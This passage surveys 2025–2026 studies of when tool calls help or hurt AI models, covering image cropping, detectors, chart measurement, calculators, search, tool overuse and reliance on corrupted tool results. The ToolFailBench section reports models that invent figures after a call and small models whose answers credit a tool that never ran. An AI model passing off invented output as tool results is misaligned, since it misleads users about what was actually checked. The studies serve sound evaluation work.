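Ma and colleagues used this account to study what models learn when trained to crop and zoom. They chose two open vision-language models from Alibaba. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with a cropping tool, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct final answers.

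The researchers saved each model every 80 steps over 1,600 steps, for 21 checkpoints including the starting point. They ran every checkpoint with and without the tool on six sets of questions about fine detail in images: V*, the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe.

At each checkpoint, the change in accuracy with the tool equals the change without it plus the change in the gap between the two. If accuracy has risen by 10 points without the tool and 12 points with it, the tool accounts for 2 of the 12. Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of both parts over all of training, and the tool's part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL.

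The 22% measures the size of the tool's part in the change and ignores its direction. For Qwen3-VL, that part was negative. The model's accuracy rose during training both with and without the tool, but it rose faster without it, so the tool's advantage shrank and the model depended on it less.

Most of what the models learned had little to do with cropping. As a control, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL the same kind of training without the tool. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively.

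Harm fell steadily in both models, while gain rose early and levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL but declined in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool more than to use it well. Part of the decline in gain is unavoidable because the remaining failures are fewer and harder, so the researchers also tracked the questions that each model had failed at the start. Tool calls fixed more and more of these, but hardly more of the ones that the models still couldn't answer without the tool.

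Ma and colleagues also tested the models with the tool's description in the input but with calls forbidden, and found that the description alone hurt performance.

| Model | No tool, no description | Description only, calls forbidden | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

These scores are far below those of the trained models, so they evidently come from the models before training. Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.8 points when it was shown the tool description but forbidden to use the tool. It lost only slightly more with a working tool, so most of that loss came from the description. Qwen3-VL lost 13.0 points when forbidden to use the tool, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model had learned to rely on crops and could not get one. When it was allowed to call the tool, its schema gain and schema harm were each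 only about one point.

Ma and colleagues then looked at what was left. On three of the question sets, they collected the questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and that the trained model also failed with the tool available. There were 370. In 271 cases the model had made no call, and two of the researchers read a random 100 of these and judged that it should have called in 82. In the other 99 cases it had called and still failed:

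- In 52, it cropped the wrong part of the image.
- In 37, the crop showed what it needed, but it answered wrongly.
- In 10, the crop was right but the object remained too small or unclear to identify.

If the sample is representative, about 220 of the 370 failures were missed calls, more than twice the number of failed calls. The first two groups of failed calls are interface errors, which a better cropping program would not fix.

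Rewarding tool use did not solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues added a small bonus for answers that were correct and used the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called it more often both on questions it failed alone and on those it could already answer. Both call gain and call harm rose.

### Calls whose result makes no difference

A model that crops an image and then answers correctly may not have used the crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by swapping the crops. They ran six open models that can crop images on five sets of detailed visual questions, with and without the tool. The models scored higher with the tool in 20 of the 30 comparisons, lower in 7 and the same in 3. The tool's effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3 points, which Mini-o3, a model that often makes many crops in a row, achieved on VisualProbe.

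Then the researchers replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. A model that relies on its crops should perform worse.

| Model, on V* | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

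DeepEyes did just as well with the wrong crops, so it hardly used the crops it requested on these questions. Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 clearly examined theirs. They often noted in their reasoning that the crop didn't match the request and asked again, often until they reached the limit on calls, which Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of runs. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. Both models could answer more than 80% of these questions from the original picture, but faulty crops left them far below that level even though the picture was still in their input.

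In a finer test, the researchers measured the model's confidence at different points within a single run. Just before a call, they made the model start its answer and recorded the probability of each option. They repeated this after the real crop and again after a random one. Each time, they subtracted the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the correct option. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised this difference by 0.41 on average and a random crop by 0.36, so most of the gain came from making a call, regardless of what it returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from the content of the crop.

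Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the runs on V* into four groups.

| Model | No call | Model already sure, or crop added nothing | Crop useful, but too many calls | Crop useful, calls well timed | Net effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 |
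| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 |

Where there was a benefit, the well-timed runs produced most of it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they contributed 7.6 points, and the other three groups together slightly reduced that gain. This is partly a result of the method, which counts a run as well timed only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer. The size of the second group is more informative. In seven runs out of ten, Qwen3-VL-8B made a crop that it did not need or that did not help.

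Training may explain the habit. When only correct answers are rewarded, a run gets the same reward whether its crop was necessary or useless. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not train any models. *OpenVisTool* (2026) describes a similar problem with learning by imitation. A strong teacher model often knows the answer without its tool calls, so a weaker model that copies it learns that calls accompany correct answers, not that the answers depend on what the calls return. To address this, the paper provides 42,000 worked examples chosen to show when and how to gather visual evidence. Training on them improved tool use in four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

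All six models in the crop-swapping tests are open, because the finer measurements need access to a model's probabilities. Commercial models may behave differently.

### A detector that contradicts the model's own eyes

Detectors and text readers can return false claims about a picture, whereas cropping only gives the model another view of it. Liu and colleagues developed ToolGate, a program that decides whether to execute a tool call. They first measured how such calls affect an agent's answers by having it pick an answer immediately before and after each one. The agent, Qwen3-VL-30B, had six tools: a text reader, a general object detector, a detector for small objects, an outlining model, a cropping tool and a model that estimates depth. It made 15,782 calls on five sets of visual questions.

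- 11.8% of the calls turned a wrong answer into a right one.
- 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one.
- 78.3% did neither.

Nearly 16,000 calls corrected about 1,860 answers and spoiled about 1,560, a net benefit of about 300. The percentages are shares of calls, not of questions, so they are not gain and harm as defined above. They also miss delayed benefits, since a call that finds a shop sign may not change the answer until the next call reads the sign.

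To find out why tool calls turn right answers into wrong ones, Liu and colleagues had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the pictures. In 309 cases the agent's answer had been right and the tool output was wrong, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong answer. The figure is rough because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the sample.

They then ran a cleaner experiment without a detector. They took photographs that people had labelled as containing a certain object, and where the detector's result would go, they typed either that it had found the object with high confidence or that it had found nothing. The agent could still see the photograph. The researchers measured the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

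| Agent's instructions | Message: object detected | Message: object not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Told to distrust tools that contradict what it sees | 0.991 | 0.461 |

One false sentence was enough to make the agent deny that a clearly visible object was there. The sceptical instructions helped a good deal and did almost no harm when the message was true, but the agent was still slightly biased towards answering "no".

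Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a detector disagrees with a model, since detectors are often right. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a picture containing a dog, and the detector finds nothing. If the detector finds nothing in 10% of pictures with a dog and in 95% of pictures without one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 99 to 1 by 0.10/0.95, which gives about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. A fall to 14% would be justified only if the detector were about 600 times more likely to find nothing when there is no dog than when there is one, and no detector in ordinary use is that reliable.

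Liu and colleagues therefore try to keep doubtful results out of the agent's input. ToolGate uses a simple statistical model to estimate whether a call is likely to correct the answer, based on the text of the run so far and the call the agent has just written, but not the image. If not, the system skips the call and tells the agent, which then carries on.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Tokens used |
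|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, every call executed | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| With a gate trained on other kinds of question | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| With a gate trained on the same kinds of question | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, every call executed | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
| With a gate trained on other kinds of question | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |

The third row overstates the gate's performance because the gate was trained on the same question sets it was tested on. The other rows mainly show savings. Asking the agent to limit its own tool use worked less well. Instructing it to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per question and lowered accuracy to 69.8%. When the agent had to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy dropped to 60.0%.

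A gate given only the agent's choice of tool, with no information about the question, reached 72.1%. Much of the waste therefore follows a pattern that a developer could find by checking which tools rarely help.

The last two rows also suggest that the larger model had little need for these tools. With a stricter gate, it made one call for every 20 questions and still got 74.4% right on average, less than a point below its score with every call. But on the two sets of high-resolution images, where enlarging should matter most, the gate in the last row lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.2 points.

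### Charts and shapes that need measuring

The tools in these experiments rarely added more than a few points, but on tasks that need exact measurement, tools can more than double a model's score. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 charts of the kinds that engineers, doctors and traders use, such as contour maps, survival curves and wind roses. A professional wrote each question, and three other experts checked it. The models could not use any tools, not even cropping. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 18 models in July 2026, got 45.0% right at its highest reasoning setting. The same models score 80% to 90% on older chart tests.

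Most failures came from misreading the image. On a diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the thickest flow into one sector and missed three thinner ones. Models did worst on three-dimensional surfaces. On a growth chart, one model followed the correct curve for a four-year-old girl but read her height as 101.5 centimetres, when the accepted range was 100 to 101.

Longer reasoning helped only somewhat. Garre and colleagues tested twelve model families at two reasoning settings. Eleven did better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all twelve was 4.5 points. In the transcripts, models often reasoned at length from a misread value instead of looking at the chart again.

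A short program can replace the judgement by eye with a measurement. Suppose the line for 100 centimetres lies at pixel row 640 of the image, the line for 105 at row 540, and the curve crosses the age of four at row 620. The height is then

100 + 5 × (640 − 620)/(640 − 540) = 101.0.

An error of ten rows would give 101.5, the mistake above. Code can also pick out the pixels of one colour to follow a thin line among overlapping ones, or handle a logarithmic axis, where the midpoint between 10 and 100 is about 32, not 55. The model still has to choose the right curve and the right two gridlines, so interface errors remain possible.

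In July 2026, Anthropic ran its Claude models on Chartography, BenchCAD and GDP.pdf, with and without tools. The tools were a cropping program and a workspace where the model could write and run code on the image file. In BenchCAD, the model sees a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds it in three dimensions. The score is the volume shared by the built shape and the original part, divided by the volume they cover together. GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, and the score in these runs was the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

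| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| BenchCAD | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 81.8% | 87.3% |

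Anthropic tested its own models, but its score for Opus 4.8 without tools is close to the 15.9% that Garre and colleagues found independently. For Opus 5 on Chartography, the totals imply a gain of between 53.4 and 70.4 points and a harm of at most 17.0, so the tools repaired at least three quarters of its failures. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 scored far higher on Chartography and BenchCAD with tools than with extra reasoning alone, at the same cost or less.

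Several things separate these results from the small effects in the cropping studies. Opus 5 had more room to improve, failing 70% of the chart questions without tools, while Qwen3-VL-235B failed only about a quarter of its questions with all six tools. Garre and colleagues widened that room by keeping a task only if at least one leading model had failed it. Claude is also far better at writing code than the small open models that Ma and colleagues trained.

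The kind of tool probably matters too. A crop gives the model another image to interpret, whereas a program can return a number. On BenchCAD, the tools let the model render the part it has built and compare it with the original views, which gives it new evidence for catching its own errors. GDP.pdf requires less of this checking because its answers mostly depend on finding and combining printed information. The models already did that well, and the tools added between 2.1 and 7.3 points.

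On the older science problems, o1-preview alone overtook GPT-4 with plug-ins within about a year. By July 2026, this had not happened on charts, where Opus 4.8 with tools scored 75.0%, well ahead of the best score by any newer model without tools. Scores without tools have probably risen since, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in its November models.

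Measurement does not help with every chart. One Chartography question is about how wide a bed of stones must be to protect the ground below a drainage pipe. The given flow is below the range of the curve for that pipe. In that case, engineers use the lowest value on the curve, 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet to get 30. Many models instead extended the curve beyond its end, and one of them also invented a formula and answered 44 feet. Using a program to measure the extended curve precisely would not have corrected this mistake.

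## Text tasks where calling a tool is worse than answering directly

On charts, a program gave the Claude models a measurement that they could not make by eye. Many text tasks offer no such advantage because the model can already do them without a tool. For example, a calculator adds little to a school word problem with small numbers, and the model can still make a mistake using it.

### The tool-use tax

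In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call the loss from using tools the "tool-use tax". They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. The only tool for GSM8K was a calculator. For HotpotQA, the models could also search and read the passages.

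In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Each problem appeared in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. In the clips problem, the added sentences gave general background about sales, reworded the facts, reported that someone called Marcus sold clips to other customers, or repeated rumours about Natalia's sales.

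Across all five versions of the GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning in text and 76.6% with the calculator. Distracting text did not cause this gap, although Zhang and colleagues present the result as being about distraction. The gap was wider on the original problems, at 93.2% against 75.4%, and both Qwen models also had a wider gap on those problems. On HotpotQA, using tools lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

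The most common failure with the calculator was stopping before the calculation was complete, which accounted for 51% to 70% of the wrong GSM8K answers, depending on the model. A made-up run on Natalia's clips shows how this can happen.

| Reasoning in text | With the calculator |
|---|---|
| May: 48 ÷ 2 = 24 | Sends 48 / 2 |
| Total: 48 + 24 = 72 | Receives 24 |
| Answers 72 | Answers 24 |

On a two-step problem, a valid calculator call can return a correct number that looks like the final answer but only completes the first step. When the model works in text, the second step follows directly from the first.

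Zhang and colleagues tested tool use in four stages to find which part of it hurts performance. The model first reasons in text. Next it gets a prompt in the tool-calling format but no tool. Then it makes real calls to a dummy calculator that returns a placeholder instead of a result. Finally it gets the working calculator. Each stage adds one thing, so the differences between consecutive stages should show how much the format and the calling protocol each hurt performance, and how much running the tool helps.

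| GSM8K, all versions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini lost 4.0 points to the format and 37.9 to the protocol, then regained 27.8 when the calculator was run. The last two figures are probably both too large, because the protocol was tested with a dummy calculator, and a model that relies on a broken tool has nothing to go on. Any points lost for that reason at the third stage are regained at the fourth, where they are counted as a benefit of the working calculator. It is safer to combine the two figures into a net effect. On that measure, calling a working calculator lowered scores by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of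 Qwen3-32B's loss came from the format alone.

Differences between the prompts may explain part of the drop in performance with the calculator. In the text-reasoning prompt, the model was told to think step by step before writing anything else. In the calculator prompt, it was told not to compute in its head and to give a brief explanation after the answer. A model that isn't allowed to think aloud before answering could do worse for that reason alone.

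Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model had correctly answered in text the questions it got wrong with a tool, and gain and harm can be calculated from their counts. With the calculator, GPT-4.1-mini solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems that it had failed in text, and failed about 16% that it had solved. For Qwen3-4B the figures were about 5% and 38%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini's gain and harm were nearly equal, at 4.4% and 5.0%.

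Better modules would not have removed the harm. When the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer regardless of the model's input, GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.2% right, less than it got with no calculator. Removing the distracting sentences also barely changed its accuracy.

The proposed repair, G-STEP, is a small neural network that acts when the model tries to give its final answer. If it estimates that the model has stopped too early, the system tells the model to check its numbers and steps and call the tool again. On Natalia's clips, a second call with 48 + 48 / 2 would give 72. G-STEP was trained on half of the problems and tested on the rest. A second version also made the model reason in words before calling again. The better of the two raised Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 74.9% on GSM8K, recovering three quarters of its loss. The recovery was 23% for Qwen3-32B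 and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Reasoning in text was still more accurate than the gated system on both sets of problems for all three models.

### Need, utility and affordability

Since the harm comes from unnecessary calls, the obvious remedy is to call tools less often. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision of whether to call a tool into three questions.

- Need: can the model answer well enough alone?
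- Utility: how much does its score change if it uses the tool?
- Affordability: is the change worth the price of the call?

A tool can improve only the answers a model would get wrong on its own, so the model's need for a tool limits the tool's utility. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the tool returns, which is unknown before the call.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question once without the tool, once with a forced call, and once deciding for itself whether to call it. Comparing the first two answers shows whether the model actually needed the tool and how much the call helped. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and things that users had mentioned to ChatGPT. Another model split each description into claims and checked them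 on the web, and the score was the share of claims that were correct.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search and 0.76 when it searched every time. When it could choose whether to search, it searched for 30% of the questions and scored 0.72. Forced searching improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling and worsened 32% of those that had been good.

One of the spoiled answers was about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and every claim was correct. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. These were reasonable results for those two words, but they didn't help the model describe the colour. It wrote about football instead, got some details wrong and scored 0.58.

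The researchers also asked each model whether it needed help with a question, without mentioning a tool, to compare its perceived need with its true need. The replies did not reliably match the model's true need or what it then did. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well but chose its searches badly. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched on the description task, although always searching would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 searched every time. Most models overspent even when the prompt stated the price of a call and the number of calls left in the budget.

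### Calling on easy questions

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models for unnecessary tool calls. Each model first attempted the GSM8K test problems eight times without tools, and a problem counted as easy for that model if at least half the attempts were right. The models could then use tools but didn't have to.

| Average accuracy | Easy, no tools | Easy, with tools | Hard, no tools | Hard, with tools |
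|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial and other leading models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 16.4% | 46.0% |
| Four models trained to use tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 18.3% | 29.1% |
| Six general open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

The hard columns somewhat overstate the gains from tools. Some problems count as hard because the model was unlucky in its eight attempts, and its score on those would have risen on a fresh try even without tools. The losses on easy problems are stronger evidence, because luck could have raised the models' scores there only a little.

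With tools, GPT-5.2 scored 4.3 points lower on easy problems and 5.8 points higher on hard ones, so tools lower its total score if more than about 58% of the problems are easy for it. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.5 points and gained 51.0, so its break-even point is about 82%.

The leading models called tools almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, averaging 0.53 and 0.58 calls per problem. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10 calls on easy problems, yet its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. For the calls alone to explain that loss, more than four in ten would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if each call fell on a different problem. Some of the loss therefore probably came from problems where GPT-5.2 made no call and the only change was the tool instructions in its input. A tool description alone similarly lowered the accuracy of vision models.

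Zeng and colleagues attribute unnecessary tool calls to models misjudging what they can do unaided and to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which doesn't penalize extra calls. When they trained models with such a reward, the number of calls grew by up to 65%. Adding a reward for making fewer calls cut them by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, at the same accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the one with fewer calls. Tool use fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by 3%.

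### Reading the need from inside the model

A model that misreports whether it needs a tool may still contain usable information about that need. For *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks that range from trivial to impossible without a tool. The tasks included multiplying 235 by 48, multiplying two numbers in the trillions, naming the capital of France and recalling an event the researchers had invented. They ran each of six open models without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed it.

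Then they recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, after it had read each task and before it wrote anything. On 900 tasks, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether a task needed the tool. They tested it on pairs drawn from 2,250 new tasks, in which one task needed the tool and the other did not. The probe gave the task that needed the tool the higher score in 89% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

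The models were much less selective about calling tools. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive also reduced calls on hard tasks, where they were necessary. Telling models to reason first about whether to call a tool worked worst with Llama. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

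If a probe finds that no tool is necessary, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence saying that it can solve the task directly, and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%.

The signal is weaker on ordinary questions, because it is often harder to tell how difficult a chat message is than a task with numbers in the trillions. Wu and colleagues trained similar predictors on the questions from their six tasks. The predictors scored between 55% and 80% on the same pairwise test for the description task, and between 54% and 67% for factual questions from real users. They still made better decisions than most models did alone. Using one of these predictors, Mistral searched for 73% of the descriptions, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

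On word problems with very large numbers, the same approach made Mistral worse. The predictor sent 43% of them to the calculator, and the score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral needed help with many of these problems, but it used the calculator so badly that calling it every time halved its score. Avoiding this would require predicting whether a call will improve the answer, and predictors of that did not work reliably. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models.

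### Right answers with weaker reasoning

In the cases so far, the harm was a wrong answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for harm even when the final answer was right. They collected 1,679 competition maths problems that Python can help with but can't fully solve, and gave 1,000 of them to seven models with and without a code interpreter. On average, the interpreter raised the share of correct final answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, going from 45.1% to 64.4%.

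If a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, a model can use code to try thousands of inputs and report the smallest result, instead of deriving it as it would have to without code. The answer may well be right, but the solution doesn't show that no smaller value exists.

The researchers compared the written solutions to problems that the models had answered correctly, using GPT-5 to judge which solution had fewer errors. On average, GPT-5 chose the solution without code 52.4% of the time. The gap in favor of solutions without code was widest for GPT-4.1-mini, at 58.6% to 41.4%. Solutions with code also omitted 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, against 46.2% for those without. They contained fewer algebra mistakes but more faulty logic and unjustified assumptions. The researchers also read the ten riskiest solutions from each model and found that 54% used code in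 place of reasoning.

These average differences are small, and the model with the 19.3-point gain is not the one whose reasoning suffered most. The judge slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code, and it clearly preferred those of Claude Opus 4, which gained 12.5 points, by 58.6% to 41.3%. The count of missing steps is also a rough measure, since a sound solution can differ from the reference. The gain outweighs the weaker reasoning for anyone who only needs the number. The weaker reasoning matters more when a person has to check the argument or when the task is to prove something.

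A one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning, according to the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. When the model was instead trained on pairs of better and worse solutions, its accuracy was 27.6%, and the judge preferred its solutions to the untrained model's 58.2% of the time.

### Calls to tools that are not there

Training a model to reason better can make it call tools wrongly more often. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had either no tools or only tools that did not fit the request, so any call was a mistake. As reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, it made more calls to invented or unsuitable tools, in proportion to its gains on the tasks. These calls increased even when the training consisted of maths problems without tools. They also increased when a model learned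 to reason by imitating examples, and when it thought step by step instead of answering directly. Prompts and further training reduced the calls to invented tools but made the models less useful.

Zeng and colleagues report that when every available tool was irrelevant, the leading models still called one 19.8% of the time, and open models did so 37.5% of the time. They suspect that weak reasoning is the cause. Yin and colleagues' result suggests the opposite and is stronger evidence, because they varied reasoning within the same model, while Zeng and colleagues compared different models.

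### Skipping, ignoring and inventing

Unnecessary tool calls are only one kind of failure. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes between kinds of failure using 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model has to call a tool whose reply is designed to differ from what the model probably remembers. For example, a share-price service might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The model can then fail in three ways.

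- Skipping: it makes no call and answers $180.
- Ignoring: it calls, receives $247.83 and answers $180.
- Inventing: it calls and reports $247.83, then adds, say, a profit figure that the service never returned.

The other 250 questions ask for explanations, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, so any tool call is unnecessary. A fixed set of rules and two judging models labelled every answer by majority vote.

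| Model | Correct use | Skipped | Ignored | Invented | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

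The most common failure was skipping a tool call for 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison, and ignoring the tool's results for the other, the smaller Llama. Seventeen of the 19 almost never called a tool when asked for an explanation, which seems to contradict the studies of overuse. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Soni's prompts explained, with examples, which questions need a tool and which don't, whereas a school maths problem is less clear-cut because a calculator is relevant but not necessary. Soni also counted refusals to answer as skipped calls, which may slightly inflate that count.

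Two small models that Soni left out of the comparison made no valid tool calls. Some of their answers still began by crediting a tool and then gave plausible figures, so a reader who saw only the answer would not know that the tool had never run. The software that reads the calls may have been partly responsible for one model's lack of valid calls.

### Do better models pay less?

Most of the models in these studies are small or old, so the drawbacks of calling tools could be temporary. Wu and colleagues tested the newest, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, on their six tasks.

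| GPT-5.5's score | No tool | Tool forced every time | Model decides | How often it called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing named things (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Users' factual questions (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% |
| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% |
| Products of two to seven numbers (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
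| Squares of numbers with up to 40 digits (calculator) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to use tools, it never scored lower than it did without them. Llama 3.2 got 17% of the shorter products right alone and none with the calculator. This supports the idea that tools do less harm as models improve, but their benefit has shrunk too. Search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the short factual questions from 0.38 to 0.76, while GPT-5.5 gained only one point from the searches it chose to make. Tools still gave it a large gain only on the very long multiplications.

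GPT-5.5 chose poorly when to search, though its choices did no harm on balance. On the short factual questions, Wu and colleagues' figures imply that forced searching corrected 11% of all answers and turned 19% from right to wrong. A perfect chooser would have searched for only the 11% and scored 0.76, while GPT-5.5 searched for 49% and scored 0.66. Part of that gap is luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run and a perfect chooser always picks the better of two. The researchers also capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have hurt the model when it had search results to work through.

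Training a model to use tools helps only if the training discourages wasted calls. Among the four tool-trained models that Zeng and colleagues tested, ReTool-32B made about three calls per easy problem, lost 6.3 points on those problems and gained nothing on hard ones. SimpleTIR-7B, whose training method screens out failed calls, gained 7.1 points on easy problems and 33.5 on hard ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B are similar in size and both date from 2024, but in Soni's test one called a tool on 78% of the questions that needed none and the other on 0%.

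## What planners do when a module returns a wrong result

In most of the experiments so far, the module worked, and the planner lost points by calling it needlessly or misusing it. But modules also return wrong results, for example when a search engine finds an outdated page or a program contains a bug. The planner might catch these errors, because it often knows the answer or can work it out. Researchers test this by deliberately making a module return a wrong result.

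### Corrupted searches, summaries and sums

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models respond to wrong results from three tools: a web search engine, a sub-agent (a second language model that reads a document and reports back) and a program that runs code. They made each wrong result by changing only the part of a correct result that mattered for the answer.

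| Tool | Task | Main corruption | Second corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A value that used to be right or is easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as German chancellor | The answer to a different question, such as "11" as German chancellor |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | One main claim becomes false | The true claims stay, and a false one joins them |
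| Code executor | 300 sums, from additions to logarithms | Every printed number is wrong by a factor of up to 2, and half have the wrong sign | The same, with factors of about 2 to 101 |

If a sum comes to 200 and the factor is 1.5, the executor prints 300, 133.3, −300 or −133.3.

The adoption rate is the share of runs with a wrong tool result in which that result reaches the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only over questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

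| Average of 14 models | Adoption, main corruption | Override, main corruption | Adoption, second corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

On their own, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a search returned a corrupted result. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the sums without help, but when the executor returned a wrong number, they reported it for about half or more of the sums they could solve.

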